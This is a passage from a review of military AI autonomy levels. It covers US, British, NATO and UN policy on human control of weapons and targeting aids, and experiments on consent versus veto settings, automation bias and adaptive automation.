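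NSPM-11 does not require a person to approve each strike, and it mentions human oversight only where it accuses competitors of neglecting it. It requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A veto setting could meet that definition, as could a system that people correct only after something has gone wrong. Commanders remain accountable, but the memorandum leaves the level of autonomy to the directive and other guidance.

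US policy also limits the influence of the companies that supply AI. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon adopted a policy early in 2026 that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance, and the government moved to end its dealings with the company. NSPM-11 then told agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The "any lawful use" policy prevents suppliers from limiting autonomy through their own usage policies, and it adds no requirement for human approval, since US policy does not ban autonomous weapons.

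Members of Congress have pushed in the other direction. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that a rushed update to the directive could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. The senator also asked how the new directive would guard against errors in targeting recommendations from decision support systems, as well as errors by weapons. A bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require personnel to monitor deployed autonomous weapons consistently. The monitoring duty would be firmer than the one in the directive, but the bill would keep the directive's undefined word "appropriate".

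The people who write the requirements are changing too. A July 2026 memorandum from the U.S. Department of Defense, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, put one office in charge of developing, buying and fielding most uncrewed and autonomous systems. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on plans for a new command for autonomous warfare. Separate guidance is meant to shorten the approvals for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Approval to buy these weapons is separate from approval to fire them, but faster purchasing leaves less time to find out which modes are safe.

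### Modes, control orders and limits

Once a weapon is in the field, its operating mode is the most visible control on its autonomy. Air-defence systems commonly offer three modes, though the names vary. In manual mode, the operator selects the target and orders the shot. In semi-automatic mode, a consent setting, the system selects a target and prepares the shot, then waits for approval. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever meets its criteria unless someone stops it, which makes this a veto setting if the crew has time to react. Patriot batteries and Aegis warships have versions of these modes, and both have shot down friendly or civilian aircraft.

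Weapon control orders set how sure the crew must be before firing. US and NATO air defenders use three:

- **Weapons hold:** fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.
- **Weapons tight:** fire only at targets positively identified as hostile.
- **Weapons free:** fire at anything not positively identified as friendly.

The mode determines whether the crew or the software acts, and the control order determines how much evidence they need. Under "weapons tight", a strict standard set by the commander, a crew in manual mode judges for itself whether an aircraft is hostile. In automatic mode, the software applies the same standard, and no person judges whether the particular aircraft meets it.

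Limits on area, time and target type can make automatic mode much safer. Suppose the base commander allows a gun to fire automatically from 02:00 to 04:00, within three kilometres, and only at objects that are moving faster than 200 metres a second and will land inside the fence. These limits protect a helicopter flying at 70 metres a second, but they also prevent automatic fire at an attack drone flying at 50. Lowering the minimum speed enough to include the drone would expose the helicopter, so the commander might keep slow objects in semi-automatic mode, where a person checks each one. The same weapon can then run at two levels of autonomy at once.

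For planned strikes, the main control is delegated approval authority, which sets which officer may approve a strike. A force might let a captain approve an attack on a vehicle in open country, require a colonel if there are houses nearby, and require a general for any strike that staff expect to kill more than a set number of civilians. Delegating authority to lower ranks saves time because fewer requests have to wait for a general.

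This arrangement has a weakness when software estimates the civilian deaths, because a wrong estimate can send the strike to the wrong officer. Suppose that a colonel may approve strikes with up to five expected deaths, and that the software predicts three where a careful analyst would have predicted nine. The colonel approves a strike that should have gone to the general. A person has approved it, as the rules require, but the general, who is supposed to examine the most dangerous cases, has not reviewed it. A force could guard against this by having people check a sample of the low estimates.

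Orders can also specify when a system must return to manual control. Sensible triggers include a lost data link, conflicting sensor readings, or a friendly aircraft entering the area. More generally, Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon that cannot stay within its limits of time and place to end the engagement or get more input from its operator. The switch is an example of adaptive autonomy if the system makes it and adaptable autonomy if the operator does. Either way, the operator takes over when the situation is most confusing, which is the problem Bainbridge described. A system that stops firing and waits gives the operator time to understand what happened, but the pause may be too dangerous for a base under rocket attack.

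### British and NATO policy

The United Kingdom's main rule, JSP 936, is a policy on AI rather than on weapons. The Ministry of Defence published it in November 2024. It covers AI throughout British defence, so it applies to software that ranks targets even if that software does not fire weapons. It requires teams to consider ethical, legal and safety risks over a system's whole life, including how people and the AI will work together. Each defence organisation must also have a senior officer who is responsible for following the policy.

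A British policy statement of 2022 requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can provide this by supervising in real time or by setting limits beforehand. The wording is almost as flexible as the American phrase. The important difference for decision support is that a British team has to justify how its ranking software divides work with the analyst, while Directive 3000.09 places no such duty on an American team.

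NATO's principles, which the allies adopted in 2021, are more general still. They are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability comes closest to setting a level of autonomy, because it calls for appropriate interaction between people and machines and for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. An ally could satisfy this with either a consent setting or a veto setting. The principles help allies compare their policies, but a commander could not use them to choose a mode for the base-defence gun.

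### The UN talks and "meaningful human control"

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Drafts from 2025 would require "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States would do this by limiting the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and by training the people who use the weapons. The drafts cover systems that select and engage targets without human intervention, so they would not apply to decision support, which Directive 3000.09 also does not cover.

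The negotiating group was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The talks work by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Even a protocol agreed at that conference could not bind any state before 2027, because a protocol takes effect six months after twenty states accept it. As of early December 2026, then, no protocol under the convention sets a level of human control, and a state's duties come from the existing law of war and its own policy.

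The drafts pair "judgement" with "control" without resolving an old dispute. The British organisation Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and its supporters want a minimum that every attack must meet. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised US directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. The example of the missile in the valley shows why supporters want a minimum. If "appropriate" can mean a decision made hours earlier by someone who will never see the target, it is hard to name a level of involvement that would be too low.

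Vagueness is a poor reason to prefer "appropriate levels of human judgment" to "meaningful human control." Some critics think meaningful human control is too vague to test, but both phrases have that problem. In 2015, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre tried to define meaningful human control. They proposed that people should make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons, that they should know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether an attack is lawful, and that designers and trainers should ensure effective control. A test official would still have to decide how much information is enough.

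The objection about speed is stronger. Suppose a radar detects rockets 15 seconds before they land and needs 5 seconds to work out where they will fall, and the gun must receive its order at least 6 seconds before impact. That leaves 4 seconds for a decision. A person might manage one rocket in that time, but a salvo of eight would allow only half a second for each. Requiring a person to approve every shot would in practice prevent an effective defence.

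Many supporters of a minimum standard do not ask for that. The ICRC, for example, wants limits on targets, duration, area and scale, along with effective supervision and the ability to switch a weapon off in time. The base-defence gun could meet those conditions, since its commander has decided in advance what it may shoot at and where. People still disagree about how far this reasoning extends. Permission to hit trucks across a province for two days leaves nearly all the judgement to the machine, whereas permission to hit rockets falling on a base for two hours leaves it little, because almost nothing else behaves like a falling rocket.

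Supporters also doubt that supervision works. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by an advocacy group, argues that automation bias and short decision times turn nominal supervision into rubber-stamping. If so, a formal power to veto would not give operators real control. How often operators behave this way will depend on the task and the time available.

Either phrase would be easier to test if it came with numbers. A standard for a particular weapon could set the largest area and longest period that one permission covers, the shortest time an operator must have to intervene, and the share of planted errors that trained crews must catch. The figures for a rocket-defence gun would differ from those for a missile that hunts vehicles, which is consistent with the American point about context. Each standard would still set a minimum that crews must meet, as supporters want.

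### What the documents leave out

Even a precise rule reveals little about practice if outsiders cannot see how officials apply it. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as still largely unforthcoming about how it applies Directive 3000.09. Congress must receive a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, but the requirement does not cover software that only ranks targets.

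The Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, found in October 2026 that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects it surveyed included work on target recognition.

Even if everyone followed the rules, the quality of the human decisions would remain unknown, because careful and hurried approvals look the same in the paperwork. System logs could record which mode was on, how long each review took and how often people overruled the software, but armed forces seldom release them. Even with the logs, researchers couldn't tell whether the rejected labels were wrong unless someone later established what each vehicle was. They can avoid this problem in a laboratory, where they plant the errors themselves and vary the autonomy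 setting.

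## Laboratory experiments that compare levels of autonomy

In a laboratory, the same person can do the same job first with a machine that needs their consent to act, then with one that acts unless they veto it. If nothing else differs between the two runs, any change in errors is due to the level of autonomy. In the experiments below, the machine's autonomy stayed fixed within each condition, and most participants were students.

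### Four drones under four settings

Rebensky and colleagues compared consent and veto directly. Their participants watched camera views from four simulated drones over a desert town and had to find a route clear of enemies for a supply convoy. The drones flew themselves and photographed the soldiers they detected. Each photograph then needed a label (friendly, enemy or neutral), and the settings differed in who supplied it:

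- **Manual:** the participant chose the label without help.
- **Advice:** a message gave the drone's opinion, and the participant still had to choose the label.
- **Consent:** the drone's label was already filled in, and the participant confirmed or changed it.
- **Veto:** the drone applied its label and filed the photograph as solved, and the participant could reopen it.

On the ten-level scale these are levels 1, 4, 5 and 7. Each person flew one five-minute mission in every setting, and the order varied between people. The researchers had the drones miss two targets in every mission and give two wrong labels whenever they did the labelling, which made them about 92 percent reliable at each job. Participants were warned to expect roughly one mistake in ten. The analysis included 41 of the 49 people who finished. Their average age was 24, and more than half had no experience with drones.

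| Measure | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.27% | 85.00% | 89.10% | 88.54% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 61.17 | 60.78 | 54.04 | 52.56 |
| Distress score | 10.12 | 10.58 | 7.43 | 8.04 |
| Wrong routes, out of 41 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Consent and veto did significantly better than manual and advice on accuracy, workload and distress. Consent and veto did not differ significantly from each other on any of these measures, nor did manual and advice.

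Advice saved people almost no effort, which is a little surprising because the machine was doing an extra job. Participants said they still had to look at each picture and pick a label, so it felt like manual work with a hint. Some began to doubt themselves when the hint was wrong. They rated advice the least effective of the four settings (3.3 out of 5, against 4.1 for consent), although the drones were equally accurate in all the settings where they labelled anything. The wording may have contributed, because the advice message said what the drone "thinks" while the consent message said what it had "marked". *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), an experiment on a search task, addresses a similar problem. Its agent tells operators which action to take next, but each piece of advice also adds to what they have to handle.

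### Why veto looks good on average

In the veto setting, an operator who ignored the screen would still have scored 83 or 85 percent. The drones missed two targets and mislabelled two, so without human help they got 20 of 24 or 22 of 26 right (the paper gives both 24 and 26 as the number of targets in a mission). Participants in the manual setting achieved about the same accuracy with a good deal of effort. Most of the 88.54 percent accuracy in the veto setting therefore came from the drones, and the operators corrected a net of about one in four of the drones' errors.

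The settings differ when the planted errors are counted separately. As autonomy rose, more participants left wrong labels uncorrected, and the largest share did so under veto. Under veto, participants also found the fewest targets that the machine had missed, fewer even than in the manual setting. Yet most said veto had helped them scan and monitor the drones. An average over two dozen targets hides these differences because the machine handles about twenty correctly whatever the person does. The targets it gets wrong may matter most to the convoy, for example when a drone labels an enemy soldier as a friend.

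Consent and veto could still have nearly equal average scores if operators under consent caught more errors but lost points elsewhere. They could plausibly lose those points by running out of time, because under consent a photograph that nobody opens within the five minutes stays unconfirmed, whereas under veto every label is in place from the start.

The cost rule in the theory section assumes that reviewers catch a larger share of errors under consent than under veto, and Rebensky and colleagues found that they did. But the experiment is a poor source for the exact value of Δd, because 41 people with two wrong labels each had only 82 chances to catch an error in each setting, and the paper gives no significance test for the catches.

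The experiment also had no condition in which people worked unaided, because the drones found and photographed the targets even in the manual setting. It therefore can't measure augmentation or synergy for the whole job. The researchers dropped six people as outliers because their trust ratings, or the number of photographs they took themselves, were far from the average. A study of automation bias should keep people who trust the machine much more than others do.

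### How little the route errors prove

The last row of the table is the weakest evidence, although it looks like the most important because the labels were meant to help people choose a route. Four people chose a wrong route in the manual setting and nobody did with advice, which is the largest gap in the row. Since the same 41 people flew both missions, the comparison depends only on the four who got one right and the other wrong. If the setting made no difference, there would be a one in eight chance of all four going wrong in the same setting, the same as the chance of four coin tosses all landing the same way. That is above the usual significance threshold of one in twenty.

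The results for consent and veto differ by only one person, and even the zero for advice is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7 percent. Rebensky and colleagues interpret the row as a sign that the middle settings keep people involved enough to decide well. They may be right, but the differences could easily be due to chance, and advice, which did best on routes, was among the worst settings for labels.

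### When the recommendation is wrong

Autonomy settings can also differ in the kind of help they give. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007), 18 participants matched friendly units to enemy targets. One aid organised the relevant information and left the choice to the participant. Three others supported the decision itself, with help ranging from a list of options to a single recommendation. The aids were right 80 percent of the time in one condition and 60 percent in the other.

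When the aids were right, people decided faster than without them. When the 80 percent reliable aids were wrong, people made more bad decisions with any of the three decision aids than with the information aid. When the 60 percent reliable aids were wrong, accuracy fell with both the decision aids and the information aid.

A person who uses an information aid still has to compare the options and may notice a problem while doing so, whereas a recommendation saves time by letting the person skip the comparison. The better aid was more dangerous in this respect, presumably because participants had learned that skipping the comparison usually worked. This is a small-scale example of Bainbridge's argument. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera with a similar finding, that people made more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate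 aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

The experiment had only eighteen participants, and a 20 percent error rate is high for a system that an armed force would field. The results are still unusually relevant to a targeting cell, because all three decision aids shared the weakness and it appeared even without a single forceful recommendation.

### Pooling eighteen experiments

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) tested whether this pattern held across the field. Their meta-analysis, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system had a higher degree of automation if it did more within one stage of the work or also took on a later stage, such as choosing an action after analysing the information.

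Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment from least to most automated, then ranked them again by performance, counting conditions as tied when the difference was not significant. They measured how well the two rankings agreed with Kendall's tau, which is +1 if every step up in automation goes with better performance and −1 if every step up goes with worse. They then averaged the taus.

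| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task by hand after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation helped people while it worked but left them worse off when it stopped working. The result for working automation is strong. The harm after it stopped is statistically significant, but that result comes from only nine experiments, four of which showed no harm. The workload result just missed significance, and two of the twelve experiments found a strong rise in workload.

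Onnasch and colleagues thought that most of the harm came when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. In the six experiments that compared automation on either side of this step, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Designers could conclude that people should keep some part in choosing what to do. However, the −0.90 rests on little data, because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, with taus of −0.82 and −1. The experiment by Rovira and colleagues, one of the six, contributed only to the routine figure, with a tau of +0.84.

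In the −0.34 result, "failure" means a complete breakdown, after which a person does the whole task by hand. A targeting system that labels a farm truck as a launcher keeps working and gives no sign of the error. In the meta-analysis, following wrong advice counted as a sign of poor situation awareness, for which the average effect was weaker and barely significant. The pooled evidence is therefore better on complete breakdowns than on errors that give no warning, which matter more for decision support.

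Researchers also disagree about how far such averages apply to real work. Jamieson and Skraaning replied to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, who had worried about inconsistent trends in individual experiments on levels of automation. They doubted that anyone could use such data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system, because they argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that cannot be inferred from their parts. A targeting cell, with its analysts, lawyers and several linked programs, is that sort of system. Their objection counts against treating a tau of −0.34 as a forecast for a particular headquarters, but not against the finding that automation can leave people unprepared.

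### Cadets identifying aircraft

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people with no military training. Kahn and colleagues, however, ran their experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, comparing them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

Each participant had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received a recommendation, either from an AI or from a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. Half of the recommendations supposedly came from an adviser that had "undergone extensive testing", and half from one still in testing. This is the advice setting, with the useful addition that participants commit to an answer before they see the AI's.

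In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to answer correctly, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of all trials with AI advice, whether that advice was right or wrong, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the predicted rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure probably overstates the problem, because they counted people as following the advice only if they switched to it. Their count of 516 cadet trials is close to the 524 expected if they included every easy round with AI advice, even the many in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept the same answer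 would count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they say that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

The researchers suggest that training explains the cadets' advantage. It may, but attendance at West Point was not randomly assigned and the two surveys took place three years apart, so other differences could also contribute. In practice rounds, cadets identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly and the public 52 percent, which is barely better than guessing between two options. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has little reason to resist bad advice. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap, which supports the training explanation, though five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

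The researchers randomised the description of the adviser, so its effect is causal. Cadets switched in 8.5 percent of trials when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when they read that it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as good calibration, which it would be in a force with honest test reports. But the researchers also randomised whether the advice was correct, so the description was unrelated to the advice's accuracy in the experiment. A false claim about testing would presumably have influenced the cadets just as much.

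### Explanations and confidence displays

If people follow wrong advice because they cannot see the reasoning behind it, showing them that reasoning, which researchers call transparency, should help. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes a common model with three tiers: the machine's proposal, the reasons for it, and the predicted outcome with its uncertainty.

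A series of experiments with uncrewed vehicles has tested whether a more transparent display helps people accept a machine's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), which used the usual task, 73 students each chose the better of two vehicles for 150 missions. In the same group's earlier experiments, people used the advice more accurately when the display was more transparent, a small to medium effect of 0.43 standard deviations. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a 2022 review, also found several studies in which both correct acceptances and correct rejections rose with greater transparency.

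*Transparent Automated Advice* notes that there were exceptions, with some experiments finding no benefit and one finding a bias towards agreeing with the machine. An explanation can help a person check the advice, but it can also just make the advice more persuasive. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations in simulated parole decisions, a civilian task. Participants agreed with the AI in 58.9 percent of cases without explanations and 56.6 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance with only 48 people. The measure didn't account for whether the AI was right, so it could have missed an improvement in when people relied on it.

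The 2024 experiment in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* added explanations and confidence scores to an uncrewed-vehicle task. Explanations made people's use of the automation more accurate, but confidence scores did not. This raises doubts about confidence ratings, a popular remedy that Rebensky and colleagues proposed to help veto operators decide which labels to review.

In the vehicle task, however, a person considers every mission anyway, and a score of 70 percent gives them nothing specific to check. In a long queue, like the one in the theory section's worked example, an analyst could use the scores to decide what to check first. An experiment on this use would need more items than people have time to review and would have to vary how well the scores identify errors.

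A general warning seems weaker than either. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), people classified images by whether dark or light cells predominated, with help from a simulated AI that was wrong about one type of image. Unassisted participants misclassified 4 percent of those images. The rate was 35 percent with the AI, and still 32 percent among people who had been warned that it could err. People could judge these images well without help, so this is automation bias in the strict sense. The warning helped more in a second phase, which tested whether participants had adopted the AI's mistake. Error rates in that phase were 24 percent without a warning, 15 percent with one, and 6 percent for people who had worked unassisted.

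### Time pressure and fatigue

Reviewers need time to decide whether to consent, and advocates of a minimum standard for human control worry that hurried reviewers will approve anything. The experimental evidence for this is weaker than the argument suggests. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, the cadets' time limits varied together with how much of the aircraft they could see, and Kahn and colleagues report no separate effect of the limit. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment based on pathologists' work, isolated time pressure better. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent. But people's performance fell further than the time limit alone could explain, so the researchers concluded that automation bias did more damage under pressure. They add that their way of simulating time pressure may have affected the result.

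If that carried over to targeting, counting how often analysts wrongly agree with the machine would give a false sense of safety. A force would also need to know how large the errors they accepted were.

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025) studied fatigue in participants who looked for undersea threats with or without software that pointed to possible targets. The software did not improve detection at times of day when participants were alert, but with it, detection did not get worse as they tired. It may therefore be more useful as a safeguard for tired crews than as an improvement for fresh ones. Tired participants also became more confident in their false alarms, so an officer who asks a tired operator "are you sure?" would get a less informative answer.

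These recent experiments only partly confirm the older pattern. In both the cell experiment and the cadet experiment, people followed wrong advice despite contrary evidence they could see, although at very different rates. The undersea experiment shows that the routine benefit, the firmest result of the 2014 meta-analysis, does not always appear. None of the experiments compared several levels of autonomy, so none retested the trade-off.

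### What a laboratory can establish

When 41 people do a mission both with automation that needs their consent to act and with automation that acts unless they veto it, their ability and their attitude to machines are the same in both settings. Rotating the order keeps practice from favouring one setting. This level of control requires a task that only broadly resembles military work.

Participants in these experiments have little at stake. The students in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* could earn a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars, and the West Point cadets received 0.1 percent of their course points for finishing the survey, however well they did. Higher stakes might make people check more carefully, or make them more willing to defer to the machine to avoid blame. The older studies also relied mostly on students. Of the experiments that Onnasch and colleagues pooled, fourteen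 used students and only three used experts. The team found no sign that expertise changed the pattern, but three experiments were unlikely to reveal a difference.

Rare failures are the hardest thing to reproduce. Rebensky and colleagues had drones mislabel two targets in five minutes. At the same rate of labeling, an error rate of one in a thousand would produce a mistake about every three and a half hours. To collect the same 82 wrong labels per setting, each of the 41 participants would have to work in each setting for about seven hours instead of five minutes. That would be expensive for a university but feasible for an armed force, which could plant errors at a realistic rate during ordinary training shifts.

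The machines in these experiments are also simpler than those now in service. The cadets' adviser and the AI in the cell experiment followed a script. So did the system in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (2025), which spotted troops in simulated satellite data and was set to be right 67 or 84 percent of the time. A script lets researchers control exactly when the machine fails, but a scripted machine cannot answer a follow-up question or give a plausible argument for a wrong label, as a language model can. Public experiments in which trained military staff use current language models at different fixed levels of autonomy seem to be very rare. It remains unclear whether being able to question the machine would help analysts find its errors, or whether its answers would lead them to overlook those errors.

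## Experiments on changing the level of autonomy during a task

A level of autonomy that suits a quiet period may not suit an attack. In adaptive autonomy the system changes its own level, and in adaptable autonomy the person changes it. *What to Automate* (2013) gives the example of a pilot adjusting an autopilot for adaptable autonomy. Under mixed initiative, either can propose a change.

There are fairly few experiments on these arrangements. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reviewed 104 studies of human-AI teaming and classed only eight as mainly about autonomy. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, reviewed 133 studies and concluded that researchers often neglect adaptability.

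### Triggers

| Arrangement | Who notices the need | Handover | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | The system, from a measurement | The system switches and informs the person | The system switches back when the measurement recovers |
| Adaptable | The person | The person selects another level | The person has to remember to switch back |
| Mixed initiative | Either | One proposes a change and the person accepts or refuses | Either proposes the return |

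An adaptive system needs a rule for when to change the level of autonomy. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) lists several kinds of trigger. A system can respond to an event, such as the start of an attack, but only if planners foresaw that event, and it will switch regardless of how well the operator is coping. It can instead measure the operator's performance, or estimate workload from signals such as heart rate. It can also use a model that predicts when operators will struggle, though such a model does not account for differences between operators. Designers can combine any of these.

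The software's confidence in its labels is another possible trigger. The software might handle high-confidence labels itself and pass low-confidence ones to an analyst. This works for errors made with low confidence, but a good decoy may lead the software to assign a wrong label with high confidence.

Mission phase is simpler to use, because a commander can decide beforehand that the software may search freely but must wait for approval once staff start choosing what to strike. But phases overlap, and *Designing by Degree* adds that many scales of automation levels fit poorly with the decision-cycle models used to divide responsibility, which makes adaptive systems harder to design.

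Under adaptable autonomy, people can respond to all the same cues, but they have to notice them while doing the rest of their work. Mixed initiative reduces that burden by having the software suggest a switch, but people then have to read and answer each suggestion, as operators do with the multi-drone advising agent.

### The handover and the way back

A system that takes on more work when its operator is busy should also give some back when the operator is less busy. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the goal as keeping the operator's workload within a proper range, because people who have too little to do lose attention and situation awareness.

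The system needs a separate threshold for switching back to consent. For example, the reviewer from the theory section can check 120 labels an hour under consent and 400 under veto. Suppose that 300 labels arrive each hour and that the system switches to veto when 30 are waiting. The queue grows by three labels a minute under consent and shrinks by about 1.7 a minute under veto. If the system returned to consent as soon as the queue dropped below 30, it would change the setting about twice a minute, and the reviewer would hardly know which one was on. If it waited until 10 labels were left, it would stay in veto for 12 minutes and then in consent for almost seven.

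The designer must also decide what happens to the 30 labels already in the queue. If the new setting applies to them, they all take effect at once, without anyone having checked them, unless the reviewer objects. Still requiring consent for them is safer, but then the switch doesn't clear the backlog that triggered it.

Handing work to a person is harder than taking it away, for the reasons Bainbridge gave. When drone software cannot identify an obstacle, it commonly gives control to the operator, who may have been watching three other drones. The handover message should at least include the reason for the handover and how much time is left.

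### An adaptive aid for supervising two vehicles

The 2009 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues is a standard example of adaptive help in a military task. Sixteen paid adults aged 18 to 28 supervised a simulated drone and a simulated ground vehicle on five-minute reconnaissance missions. They had six seconds to identify each of 20 targets from the drone, and each time the ground vehicle stopped, they had to decide whether it should continue or take another route. They also answered radio calls and pressed a key whenever an icon on the map changed position.

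That last task, which measured whether people kept track of the battlefield, is hard. In a preliminary experiment without any aid, participants noticed 35 percent of icon moves while they worked on the drone task, and only 13 percent when the ground vehicle's status bar flashed at the same time.

Each participant flew 12 missions, four in each of three conditions:

- **Manual:** the participant did everything.
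- **Fixed aid:** software took over identifying the drone's targets halfway through every mission.
- **Adaptive aid:** the same software took over halfway through, but only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the four icon moves so far.

The first two rows below cover the second half of the missions. Workload is the participants' own rating from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Manual | Fixed aid | Adaptive aid |
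|---|---|---|---|
| Icon moves noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both aids did significantly better than manual control on all three measures. The adaptive aid also beat the fixed aid on icon moves and workload, but not significantly on the awareness questions, of which there were only two in each half-mission. The relative gain in icon moves over the fixed aid was about 35 percent. (The paper gives 54 percent in one place and 34 percent in another, and only the lower figure fits its averages.)

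The advantage over manual control is believable, since the software removed one of the participants' main tasks. The advantage over the fixed aid is much harder to explain, because the two conditions were almost the same. The adaptive rule turned the software on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions. In those missions, participants received the same software at about the same moment as in the fixed condition, apparently with the same announcement.

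The remaining four missions could add only about 6 points to the adaptive average, less than half of the 15-point gap, even if participants had noticed every icon move in them and none in the matching fixed-aid missions. Most of the gap therefore arose between missions in which people received the same treatment. Parasuraman and colleagues also got the same statistical results when they left out the people whose performance had kept the software off.

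The difference could be due to chance, although it was statistically significant. The missions may also have run differently in some way that the paper does not describe. Participants' beliefs about the AI could matter too. Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the influence of AI autonomy on AI explainability levels*, cite research in which people performed better merely because they perceived an AI as adaptive, but this could explain the difference only if participants knew which kind of mission they were flying. Whatever the cause, the experiment is good evidence for helping overloaded operators, but not for timing that help by their performance.

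The trigger was also noisy because it relied on only four icon moves. An operator who notices 60 percent of moves on average would catch fewer than two of the four about 18 percent of the time, and would get help without needing it. One who notices only 30 percent would catch at least two about 35 percent of the time, and would get no help. A longer test would be more accurate but slower to respond.

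Noise also weakens the paper's conclusion that adaptive help "levels" performance. In the first set of low-load missions, 13 people triggered the software and three did not, and afterwards the two groups noticed about the same number of icon moves. People selected for a bad score on four items tend to do better on the next four even without help, and a group of three is too small to show that a difference has disappeared.

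A fairer test would pair participants, giving one help whenever their own performance dropped and the other help at the same moments, regardless of how they were doing. If the first person did better, the reason would be that the help was timed to their own performance. This test would need longer missions with several possible switching points, including some where the software switched off again. In the 2009 experiment, it stayed on until the mission ended.

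### Delegation by named plays

Adaptable autonomy would add little work if a person could change the level with a single instruction. Miller and Parasuraman proposed a way to do this in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007). Their delegation interfaces let an operator assign work to software roughly as a supervisor assigns it to a subordinate. The operator calls a "play", a shared, named routine like those in team sports.

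A play called "watch the road", for instance, might send two drones to opposite ends of a road, keep them above a set height and report any vehicle that stops. An operator in a hurry can call the play and let the software work out the details. If the operator has more time or more doubts, they can specify that one drone must stay south of the river, or fly one drone by hand and leave the other to the software. The level of autonomy depends on how much the operator specifies, and the operator can take back work one piece at a time.

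In 2005, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues tested a simple way to change the level of autonomy during a task, using RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag between teams of robots. Players could call automated plays, direct robots themselves, or mix the two, and the researchers reported that this flexible interface improved players' performance. But a game has a small, fixed set of useful plays, and a real enemy may do something that no play covers. The contractor Perceptronics Solutions (2007) also noted that there were still few experiments on people supervising uncrewed vehicles.

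A later trial applied the same principle to drone searches. In this mock search for radioactive debris, described in Aerospace America, users could mark areas of interest and let the drone plan its whole search, set a few waypoints and let the software connect them, or fly by joystick to look at one spot. A pilot with about 75 real search-and-rescue missions found the cones that stood in for debris and thought the exercise was realistic. This shows that an expert can work with such a system, but not that the pilot searched better than with a joystick alone.

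### Preferences across the phases of a cyber incident

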